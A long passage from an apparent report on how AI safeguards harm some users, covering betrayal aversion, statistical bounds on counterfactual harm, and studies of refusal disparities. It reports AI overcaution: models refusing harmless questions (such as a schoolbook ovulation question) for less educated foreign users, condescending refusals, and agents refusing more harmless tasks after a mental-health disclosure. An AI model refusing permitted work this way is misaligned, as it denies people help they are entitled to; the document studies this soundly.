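The charge of circularity is less damaging than it sounds. A grieving family's loss of trust is real even if it is irrational, and a regulator who wants to reduce suffering can't ignore it. The size of the trade-off is a bigger problem for Koehler and Gershoff. Someone who prefers the first car accepts 100 more deaths from impact to avoid one death from the airbag. The wider damage could justify this only if one airbag death were about a hundred times as bad as an ordinary crash death. Their argument could justify giving an airbag death some extra weight, but far less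 than that.

The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that people were following any rule about betrayal, because a device can't literally betray anyone and people accept anaesthesia although it occasionally kills patients. But anaesthesia is mainly meant to prevent pain, so a patient who dies from it hasn't suffered the harm it is meant to prevent. Vaccines are a closer comparison, and Koehler and Gershoff found the effect with them.

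Commenting on Sunstein's article, the psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Luis Uhlmann suggested a less contentious test of error, under which a judgement is mistaken if the person who made it would reject it after reflection. The 2011 results suggest that some people's preference for the more dangerous car would fail this test, since a better picture of the risk weakened it. Others might see the same picture and still refuse an airbag that could kill them.

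Sunstein also considered whether the preference might be more like a taste than a moral judgement. He proposed asking people to choose safety devices for friends or relatives, and expected "substantially identical results". Gershoff and Koehler later found that people who chose for someone else showed less aversion, which counts against his prediction. This makes the reaction look more like personal dread than a principle, since a principle against rewarding betrayal should apply equally to a friend's car.

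### What trust games can show about devices

Economists have studied betrayal in experiments that use real money. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) combined earlier American results with new experiments in five other countries, with 833 participants in total. In their trust game, the first player can choose a guaranteed 10 points for each player or leave the decision to a second player. The second player can then give both players 15 points, or take 22 and leave the first player with 8.

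The researchers asked each first player for the lowest chance of the second player sharing fairly at which they would take the gamble. Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any chance above 29%. Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a random draw replaced the second player's decision. People generally demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries and largest in Oman. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports that people typically accepted a 30–40% chance of a good result from the random draw but demanded a much higher one from another player.

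An earlier paper, *What you don't know won't hurt you*, suggests that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could also have contributed to this difference. Its experiments, also reported in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011), avoid this problem by changing only what players find out. In the ordinary version of the game, 65% of first players trusted their partner. In another version, the researchers paid first players according to a decision drawn at random from all the second players, so they never learned what their own partner had done. The odds were the same, but 92% took the gamble. Many people evidently wanted to avoid knowing that their partner had cheated them.

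Not everyone reacts like this. Aimone and colleagues measured the same 56 people in both kinds of game. About 45% demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 32% did the opposite, and 23% made no distinction. Some people felt the effect strongly, but it was small on average, with participants demanding a 53.5% chance of fair treatment from a person and 49.4% from a random draw.

These games can't show that people feel betrayed by a machine. An airbag has no intentions and gains nothing by killing someone, so it is more like the random draw than the second player. The games are relevant only if people see someone behind the device who made a choice, as the Parents' Coalition did when it blamed an industry that it said had long known of the danger. If people do see the device this way, owners should object less when its makers disclosed the danger and tried to fix it than when they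 kept quiet, even if the number of deaths is the same. The airbag experiments, as Sunstein and Aimone and colleagues describe them, don't test this.

Betrayal aversion can also make people behave better. When Aimone and Houser told the second players that their partners would never find out who had cheated them, the share who cheated rose from 66% to 85%, even though cheating cost the partners the same amount of money either way. The second players had apparently held back partly to spare their partners the added hurt of knowing who had betrayed them. If companies are at all similar, they will take more care to prevent harms that customers can trace to their products. This is a reason to tell people when a safeguard has affected them, even though some will be angry.

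### Harm by acting and by doing nothing

People react to vaccines in a similar way to airbags. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm that results from doing nothing. They asked people to make hypothetical decisions about vaccinating a child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills ten in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine prevents the disease but kills five in every 10,000 who receive it. Vaccination halves a child's risk of death. In choices like this, some participants still thought it worse to vaccinate than not to.

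Participants also became more reluctant when they knew that some children might be at special risk from the vaccine, even though nobody could find out which ones. This is a mistake, because parents can then only go by the average risk, which already includes those children. With the airbag, by contrast, drivers could find out whether they were at special risk by measuring their distance from it. Announcing that a safeguard harms a minority, without telling people how to recognise whether they belong to it, may frighten everyone away.

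*The omission strategy* (2011) calls the preference for harm by omission highly replicable in the laboratory. In one example, people tended not to redirect a food truck from a small group of starving people to a larger one, although more people would starve as a result. Such choices are hypothetical, but many parents in England and Japan acted similarly in the 1970s, when they stopped vaccinating their children against whooping cough after reports that the vaccine had caused injuries. Epidemics followed.

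Sunstein considers omission bias closely related to betrayal aversion. The two overlap, since Gershoff and Koehler found that people were less put off by a device that did harm by failing to act. But omission bias can't fully explain the original airbag result, because participants had to choose one of two cars, so neither choice was an omission.

People's wish to punish the maker can also make them less safe. Sunstein describes an experiment in which Baron and Ritov asked people to set a penalty for a company whose vaccine or birth control pill had harmed someone. Some participants learned that a higher penalty would make the company try harder to make a safer product. Others learned that it would probably lead the company to abandon the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases.

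This kind of anger is also fairly predictable. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that when six or twelve people rate how outrageous an injury case is, their judgement predicts that of other groups well. A company can therefore expect a death caused by its safety product to bring it a heavy penalty, while the people the product saves will mostly never know it. That gives the company a reason to withdraw a product that does more good than harm. (Compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, which a later section covers, partly address this problem.)

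### Why AI refusals may provoke less anger

Researchers have very little direct evidence on how people judge harm caused by an AI safeguard compared with harm caused by its absence. They could adapt the airbag experiment by offering people two chatbots, one of which causes fewer deaths overall but occasionally harms someone through its safety feature. For now, the research on cars, vaccines and trust games gives only rough guidance.

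Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, probably works against airbags but in favor of chatbot refusals. An airbag harms people by acting, while a car without one harms them by doing nothing. A chatbot's refusal, however, looks like doing nothing, and a dangerous answer looks like an action. If people judge chatbots as they judge vaccines, they will be too hard on a company whose model gives a harmful answer and too forgiving of one whose model turns away someone in need.

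A user who is refused may see it differently. A chatbot converses with its users, and some trust it much as they would a person, so the results of trust games may apply better to chatbots than to airbags. Tang and colleagues describe users who felt abandoned, which is consistent with this. But a user who quietly closes the app doesn't make the news, so the general public may never hear of the harm.

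Alerts are more like airbags, because the system does something to the user. If the system alerted a violent parent to a teenager's conversation and the parent hurt the teenager, reporters could trace the injury to the safeguard as easily as investigators traced a child's death to an airbag. A company guided by public anger would then fix its alerts first, even if its refusals were hurting more people.

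## Estimating how many people a safeguard harms

A company that doesn't want to set its priorities by public anger needs to know how many people each safeguard hurts. The obvious method, a randomised trial, gives only the safeguard's net effect, even if the trial is perfect, with unlimited users and no dropouts. In such a trial, the company switches the safeguard on for a random half of its users and compares the two halves.

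### Why a trial gives only the net effect

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each user two potential outcomes, one with the safeguard and one without it. If each outcome is either harm or no harm, there are four types of user.

| | No harm with the safeguard | Harm with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm without it** | Safe either way | Harmed by the safeguard |
| **Harm without it** | Helped by the safeguard | Harmed either way |

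Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the safeguard. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial shows how common each outcome is in each group, but not which outcome a person in one group would have had in the other.

Let p0 be the rate of harm without the safeguard and p1 the rate with it. The people who make up p0 are those the safeguard would help and those who come to harm either way. The people who make up p1 are those the safeguard harms and, again, those who come to harm either way. Subtracting one from the other removes the people they have in common:

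p0 − p1 = fraction helped − fraction harmed

The fraction harmed is the share of people who suffer a harm with the safeguard that they would have escaped without it. If a trial finds that 2% of users suffer the harm without the safeguard (p0) and 1% suffer it with the safeguard (p1), the safeguard may have helped 1% of users and harmed nobody, or helped 2% and harmed a different 1%.

The trial does set limits. Everyone the safeguard harms is among those who come to harm with it, so the fraction harmed can't exceed p1. These people would all have been fine without it, so the fraction can't exceed 1 − p0 either. The equation above also makes the fraction harmed equal to p1 − p0 plus the fraction helped, so it must be at least p1 − p0, and it can't be negative. Together:

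max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

These limits are called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning every value between them fits the trial's results equally well, so a bigger trial of the same kind can't narrow them.

Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that the two bounds meet only when the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. NHTSA's investigators came close to such a case by counting only slow crashes, in which almost nobody would have died without an airbag. For drivers aged 70 and over, whose death rate airbags barely changed, the bounds are useless because the number killed by airbags could be anything from zero to all the older drivers who died in cars with airbags.

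### What dividing users into groups adds

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 5,000 of whom belong to a minority that the company suspects its new safeguard will hurt. A large trial lets the company estimate how many people in the minority, and how many other users, would come to harm with and without the safeguard.

| Users | Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | Harmed by it, at least | Harmed by it, at most |
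|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 in the majority | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 in the minority | 50 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Both groups added up | 2,050 | 1,150 | 100 | 1,150 |
| All users, without the split | 2,050 | 1,150 | 0 | 1,150 |

Aggregate harm falls by 900 cases, or 44%. But harm in the minority rises by 100 cases, so the safeguard must have harmed at least 100 people there. A company that looked only at the bottom row could miss this and believe that the safeguard harmed nobody. In general, the lower bound on the number of people harmed is the sum of the net increases in all the groups that did worse.

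Splitting users into groups doesn't lower the upper bound when harm is rare in every group, because the bound is then the total number of people who came to harm with the safeguard in place. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), which applies such bounds to models of how patients respond to treatment, warns that the upper end is "not evidence that this much harm actually occurs".

The number of people the safeguard harmed depends on how far the same people are at risk with and without it. If the two risks were unrelated within each group, the safeguard would have harmed about 1,130 of the 1,150. But for most AI safeguards the risks seem likely to be related, because someone in a severe crisis is probably in more danger than other users whatever the chatbot does. Many of the 1,150 would therefore probably have come to harm without the safeguard.

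A company can often lower the upper bound by recording when the safeguard acts. If a filter never fires in someone's conversations, their experience is usually the same as it would have been without it. (In the model in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, two treatments that bring a patient to the same state likewise lead to the same final outcome.) If only 300 of the 1,150 people had ever triggered the filter, it harmed at most 300. This works less well for trained refusals, because the training may also change answers that aren't refusals. The records also leave out people who never ask because they expect a refusal.

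Kallus tested the method on a real experiment in which French job seekers received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private, so a government might switch everyone to it. The results alone were consistent with the switch harming nobody. But when Kallus also used the job seekers' recorded characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off with public counselling.

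Dividing users into groups can also produce false evidence of harm. In a small group, harm may rise by chance, and adding up only the increases inflates the lower bound on how many people are harmed. Kallus deals with this by using one part of the data to predict who will do worse and another part to measure whether they do. If the predictions are wrong, the estimated lower bound should be too low rather than too high, at least in a large randomised trial.

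### Giving extra weight to harm the safeguard causes

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) bases a decision rule on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The rule counts each person the treatment helps as a gain of one and each person it harms as a loss of some larger number, called the weight.

In the chatbot example, if the safeguard harmed *h* people, it must have helped 900 + *h*. With a weight of 2, its value is 900 + *h* − 2*h*, or 900 − *h*. The safeguard is therefore worth having if it harmed fewer than 900 people, but the trial shows only that it harmed between 100 and 1,150. It is worth having for every *h* in that range if the weight is below about 1.8, and for none if the weight is above 10. For weights in between, the right decision depends on *h*, which nobody can observe.

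Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this uncertainty by preparing for the worst case, but there is more than one way to do that. Two companies with the same data could reach different decisions even if both gave harm a weight of 2. A cautious company might launch the safeguard only if it would be better than no safeguard even in the worst case. It would hold back, because the value could be as low as −250. Another company might try to minimise its largest possible regret, meaning the gap in value between its decision and the best one it could have made with full knowledge. It would launch, because launching could turn out at most 250 worse than holding back, while holding back could turn out 800 worse than launching.

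They would agree if they could exempt the minority. With a weight of 2, the safeguard at worst breaks even for the majority, but it is bad for the minority whatever the true figures are. An exemption would also cut the total from 1,150 cases to 1,050. Even then, the safeguard could still be harming up to 1,000 people in the majority whom no recorded trait distinguishes from the rest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their rules to the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery to help doctors diagnose them. The catheter can lead to life-saving treatment, but after adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points. The rules' recommendations changed a great deal when they varied the weight on causing a death from half to twice the weight on failing to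 prevent one, and when they changed the worst-case rule. The bounds were also wide. Using the catheter on almost everyone could have harmed up to 30% of patients, and using it on almost nobody could have failed to help up to 25%.

### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Some statisticians reject decision rules of this kind. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called a related approach promoted by the computer scientist Judea Pearl "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguished two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have without it. Interventionist harm occurs when people with the same known characteristics do worse on average with the treatment than without it, which a trial can measure.

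Sarvet and Stensrud pointed out that more people will generally die under a rule based on counterfactual harm than under one that minimises deaths. The rule's supporters can answer that they value some deaths differently, but then nobody can check whether the rule has worked, because no patient learns which of the four types they were. Sarvet and Stensrud also objected that the choice between worst-case rules is subjective, as it is for the two companies above.

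Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, argued that individual-level reasoning leads to better decisions, particularly when researchers combine a trial with data on what people choose for themselves. In their invented example, a drug raises men's chance of surviving a year from 21% to 49% in a trial. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug killing nobody. Combined with data on men who chose whether to take the drug, they show that it kills 21% of all men, who would have lived without it.

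Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the extra data help because they reveal a subgroup. Among the 30% of men who would have avoided the drug, all die if they take it and 30% die if they don't. Comparing average outcomes in that group would reveal the harm without any theory about unobservable types. They proved that, with data like these, the two approaches always agree on whether there is evidence of harm.

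The example also shows how a counterfactual rule can go wrong when the decision-maker ignores the subgroup. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so anyone who gave a death caused more than 2⅓ times the weight of a death prevented would withhold it from all men, and only 21% of them would survive.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) presents a simpler objection. Someone has to play with either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is clearly safer. But if the two results are independent, switching to it saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have survived the six-chamber gun with probability 5/42. If a death caused by the switch counts twice as much as a death prevented by it, the rule recommends the more dangerous gun.

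Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answered that the same preference can be reasonable in another setting. They applied the same odds to a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. With bail, 86% of people avoid rearrest before trial, compared with 83% if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to harm done by the state. But people who would be rearrested after release are probably also more likely to be rearrested on bail, so the share harmed by bail could be much lower than 12%.

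Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the extra weight can make sense when the victims differ from other people in some stable way. Their example is two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a different genetic condition. Changing antidotes sacrifices one group of people for another, whereas changing guns only changes everyone's odds. Similarly, the extra weight is easier to defend for an AI filter that blocks the same biologists every day than for one that misfires at random on one conversation in a thousand.

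Comparing more than two options in pairs can also give circular results. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak ones than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A company that compared three versions of a filter in pairs, each time choosing the one that left more users better off, could likewise find that every version loses to one of the others. This can't happen if the only outcomes are harm and no harm, and preventing a harm counts as much as causing one, because the version with the lower rate of harm then wins each comparison.

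Koch and colleagues proved that counterfactual preferences can be consistent if the decision-maker ranks complete combinations of what happens and what would have happened. These preferences can become circular when someone turns them into a ranking of actual outcomes that depends on which options are available. The proof answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't solve the problem of measurement. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) identifies the counterfactual rules whose results researchers can estimate from data. When there are only two options, such as launching a safeguard or not, each of these rules leads to the same decision as some ordinary rule based on actual outcomes. Researchers can't evaluate the other counterfactual rules exactly.

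The critics' position is more practical for a developer. A company can give extra weight to the measured increase in harm among minority users, here 100 cases, without guessing how many others the safeguard harmed. In *The Application Matters* (2026), Mikhaeil similarly argues that "do no harm" in medicine concerns a doctor's duty to each patient, and that statisticians can help more by finding and reducing disparities between groups. The upper bound is still useful as a warning, because a high one gives the company a reason to look for subgroups it hasn't thought of.

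### What a developer has to measure

The most important step is to decide at random who gets the safeguard first. A company can release it in stages to all accounts, in random order over a few weeks, and use the accounts still waiting as the comparison. If the company starts with one country or with paying customers, it can't separate the effect of the safeguard from differences between the users. Comparing the months before and after launch is also unreliable, because the model and the news change too.

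Delaying a safeguard could lead to deaths it would have prevented, so the trial should stop once the result is clear. A trial of a filter against biological weapons can measure only the harm to users, because the disaster the filter guards against is too rare to occur during a trial.

The company also needs to measure what happens to people, not just how often the model refuses. It could ask users a few weeks later whether they found the information elsewhere, contacted a doctor or got worse. Users who leave after a refusal are the hardest to reach and may have fared worst. If 200 of the 5,000 minority users don't reply, up to 200 cases of harm could go uncounted, which is more than the 150 in the table.

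A company should name the subgroups before the trial, based on how the safeguard works. For a self-harm filter, these might include people with depression, bereaved people and nurses. Testing 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The company can still search the results for unexpected groups, but it should then check any findings on new data.

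Ordinary samples contain too few minority users to detect harm to them reliably. In the example, the safeguard raises the minority's rate of harm from 1% to 3%. A trial needs about 770 minority users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, according to the standard formula. Because minority users are 5% of all users, a random sample would need about 31,000 people. If harm were ten times rarer, it would need more than 300,000. A trial of 1,000 users would include about 50 from the minority, with perhaps one case of harm among them. Recruiting extra minority users is much cheaper than enlarging a random sample, and Kallus notes that researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it if recorded characteristics explain how it differs from the population.

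The hardest problem is that a company doesn't know, or shouldn't store, many of the relevant traits, such as a psychiatric diagnosis or immigration status. Guessing them from behaviour is intrusive, and the guesses may be too inaccurate to help. Suppose the company correctly identifies 4,000 of the 5,000 minority users but also wrongly includes 6,000 from the majority. If its mistakes are unrelated to risk, the net rise in harm in this mixed group is only about 17 cases, so the company can show that the safeguard harmed about 17 people instead of 100. If it wrongly includes 8,000 from the majority, the rise disappears.

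A better option is to invite volunteers to disclose the trait to an outside research group, which links the trait to the trial results and gives the company only totals. Volunteers may differ from people who prefer to keep a diagnosis private, so the company should also compare users by what they were doing when the safeguard acted, such as asking about a medicine or describing a bereavement. For a filter, the company can run the same check silently in the half of the trial without the safeguard and record when it would first have fired. It can then compare outcomes for the same kind of request in both halves without asking anyone for a diagnosis.

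## Controlled tests of which users AI safeguards serve worse

Testing a chatbot is easier than running a trial on its users, because a researcher can send it the same request repeatedly and change only the description of the user. The researcher then compares how often the chatbot refuses and how good its answers are. If it answers a question from a neuroscientist but refuses the same question from a fisherman, the description must be the cause, provided the researcher repeats the test enough to average out the randomness in the replies.

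A good test uses both harmful and harmless requests. Extra refusals of harmless requests hurt the group, while extra refusals of harmful requests are what the safeguard is for, so judging the trade-off requires measuring both.

### Education, English and country of origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. One described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling and wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. As a control,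 they also asked each question without a biography.

The tests covered the 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. The table shows the share of questions each model refused to answer.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Foreign, more educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 10.9% |
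| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3-8B | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Claude refused less educated Americans and highly educated foreigners at about its usual rate. It refused three times as often only when users were both foreign and less educated. A company that tested education and nationality separately could easily have missed this.

Some of these refusals look like a safeguard triggered by mistake. Claude gave the answer (nuclear) when it was asked, with no user biography, which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat. When the biography described a less educated Russian, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. With less educated users from Russia or Iran, it also avoided some questions about anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. One was a schoolbook question about ovulation,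 and refusing to answer it protects nobody.

Claude also sometimes refused for reasons unrelated to danger, explaining that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village and that it didn't want to mislead them. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones.

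Accuracy also fell for some users, which is a separate problem. Claude answered 95.6% of the SciQ questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian with the same hobbies. Refusals count against these scores, so they explain part of the fall. GPT-4 and Llama hardly refused anyone, so any accuracy they lost came from wrong answers. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison. Llama's SciQ score dropped from 88.7% to 77% or less with every biography, including the highly educated American's, which suggests that the extra text itself reduced its accuracy. Wrong answers like these make nobody safer, so they are a product defect rather than a harm accepted for the sake of a safeguard.

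The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers wrote the biographies. With a different set, Claude's SciQ score for less educated Iranians was about 80% instead of 69%. Developers had replaced all three models by the time Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of a leading AI conference in March 2026. The percentages therefore don't describe current products, but the study still shows the value of testing combinations of traits.

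### Agents told about a mental health condition

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested newer models and measured both sides of the trade-off. The models worked as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. Yildirim used 176 malicious tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and their harmless counterparts.

Each model received every task in three versions. The first had no biography, the second began with a short biography of a project coordinator who liked reading, films and travel, and the third added one sentence to that biography: "I have a mental health condition." The fair comparison is between the second and third versions, because even the biography without the disclosure made most models more cautious.

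Claude Opus 4.5 refused 38.1% of the harmless tasks when given only the bland biography and 46.0% when also given the disclosure. Its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 94.9% to 95.5%. The disclosure led Opus to refuse 14 more harmless tasks and one more harmful one, and led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to refuse eight more harmless tasks and three more harmful ones. Both models already refused about nine in ten harmful tasks or more, so most of the additional refusals could only be of harmless ones.

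Refusals rose more in models that had been refusing less. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each refused between 9 and 11 more harmful tasks after the disclosure, but this prevented only a modest amount of harm. Yildirim had another model grade how fully each agent completed its task, and the average score on harmful tasks fell from 32.1% to 29.2% for DeepSeek and from 46.9% to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 also became less useful on harmless tasks, where its score fell from 55.7% to 51.9%.

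The effects are small, and some were no longer statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. But most of the changes went in the same direction, though one model, GPT-5 mini, refused slightly fewer harmful tasks after the disclosure. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models' caution may be specific to mental health.

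Yildirim doesn't claim that the cause is stigma. A model may treat the disclosure as a sign that the user is vulnerable, a separate safety system may react to the words, or the extra sentence may simply change how much weight the model gives to the instructions. The cause matters for the remedy. Many chatbots now remember what users told them in earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned a diagnosis could meet more refusals months later while asking for help with a spreadsheet. If the words alone trigger the caution, a developer could keep health information out of unrelated tasks. That would do little for people who ask about their health directly. (The next section covers what refusals do to people in distress.)

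### Fewer refusals or more help

Yildirim's tests without a biography also give a rough measure of false refusals among models that were current at the start of 2026.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Average score on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 35.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 44.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 48.9% | 10.1% |
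| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 88.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 94.3% | 5.5% |

The harmless tasks are counterparts of malicious ones, so these rates are probably far higher than in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing models. Models that did less harm generally refused more harmless work, but the size of this tradeoff varied. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku scored about the same on harmful tasks, yet GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless ones.

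GPT-5.2 refused only about half of the harmful tasks but seldom completed the rest. OpenAI's method of giving partial safe answers instead of refusals, described earlier, could produce this pattern, but the model may also have tried the tasks and failed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5.2's advantage looks smaller in the scores on harmless tasks. It refused less often than Haiku but scored 62.3% to Haiku's 64.2%, so it didn't get more harmless work done. A partial answer may not count as a false refusal even though the user still lacks what they needed, like the pyrotechnician in OpenAI's example. To find out whether partial answers help, a developer should measure how much of the task the user could finish as well as how often the model refused.

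Narrowing the safeguard reduces the number of people wrongly stopped instead of what each of them loses. Anthropic did this when it cut the biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. However, the people still affected may be a more concentrated group, because questions about symptoms and lab results are easy to exempt, while professional drug research looks more like weapons work. An average improvement of 85% could help a drug researcher very little, so a developer should report false refusals by type of user or request both before and after a redesign.

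### Dialect and language

Researchers found unequal errors in safety filters well before chatbots became popular. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers trained on tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the problem, because people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was in. A filter meant to protect minorities from abuse was therefore more likely to silence some of them. Better instructions to labellers could reduce this error without letting more abuse through.

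In comparisons between languages, the best-documented problem is that models which reliably refuse harmful requests in English give substantially more harmful answers in other languages. A Hindi speaker may therefore get less protection than an English speaker, but this is a gap in the safeguard rather than a harm it causes. Strengthening refusals in Hindi is the obvious response, but it may have side effects.

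Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for the source of such side effects inside three small open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They translated 7,745 English questions about harmful or ethically doubtful uses of technology into seven other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

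For each language, the researchers picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. Each feature pushes the model's internal state in a particular direction. To see whether safety and language were mixed together, they measured how similar each safety feature's direction was to that of the closest language feature, then averaged the results. An average near zero means the model handles safety and language separately.

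In Llama and Qwen, the two overlapped most in the late layers, where the signals about safety were also strongest. In Gemma they stayed largely separate. Switching safety features off or strengthening them changed how often the model gave harmful answers, but it could also make replies less fluent or change their language, in the extreme case entirely. The measured overlap predicted how large these side effects would be.

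An engineer who adjusts safety features for Hindi speakers in a model like Llama may therefore make its Hindi worse, while the same adjustment in a model like Gemma probably carries less risk. This suggests that the trade-off between protecting a group and serving it well depends partly on the model's design, as it did on the design of airbags. But the study covers only small models and counts harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether people who write in Hindi or Arabic are wrongly refused more often.

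### Age checks and their errors

In an age check, the trait that matters is age, which the system has to estimate. ChatGPT's initial check does not use the person's face. OpenAI says the signals it uses include the general topics of a person's conversations, the times of use and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth the person gave. It can also change, so an adult may lose the full version of ChatGPT after using it for some time.

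Adults misclassified as teenagers now get a version of ChatGPT that differs more from the adult version than it did at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, a ban on romantic language and prompts that steer students away from shortcuts on homework. A misclassified adult at college could ask for an answer and get a guided exercise instead.

OpenAI has described the system's signals in some detail but gives no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, puts the share of minors that the system at times mistook for adults at roughly 12%. With around 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million people. The minority here is harmed by the reverse error, in which adults are mistaken for minors. That error rate is probably not small, because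 OpenAI chooses the teenage version whenever it is unsure, and a system that does this and still misses 12% of minors evidently can't separate the two groups reliably. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users, each percentage point of error would affect eight million of them.

Persona, an outside company, handles appeals. It deletes the user's selfie or identity document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. A successful appeal also exempts the account from future estimates. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to appeal, but according to its current help page, only adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the full version can appeal at any time. For others, the option depends on the account. If Persona also takes an adult for a minor, ChatGPT may keep the restrictions, and the page describes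 no further appeal.

TechRadar reported that many adults objected more to giving extra personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake than to the extra step itself. Some of them will presumably accept the restrictions rather than appeal. The number of successful appeals would therefore understate the number of errors, especially among people with a strong reason to protect their identity.

### Estimating age from a face

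When a user appeals with a selfie, an age estimate based on the face may replace one based on behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of software that estimates age from photographs of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which uses about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On one set of visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. But accuracy depended strongly on the algorithm, the quality of the picture, and the person's sex, age and region of birth, and no algorithm was best for everyone.

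NIST has kept adding results to its age estimation benchmark. In February 2026, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. By May, average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

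An average error of nearly three years is still large when the legal limit is 18. Many systems therefore set a higher cut-off, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for another proof of age. The best algorithm in the May results wrongly passed about 1.7% of underage people at that cut-off. Young adults bear the burden of these extra checks. The table gives rough estimates of how often a system would stop people of different ages, assuming that its errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 2.8 years and that it guesses too high as often as too low.

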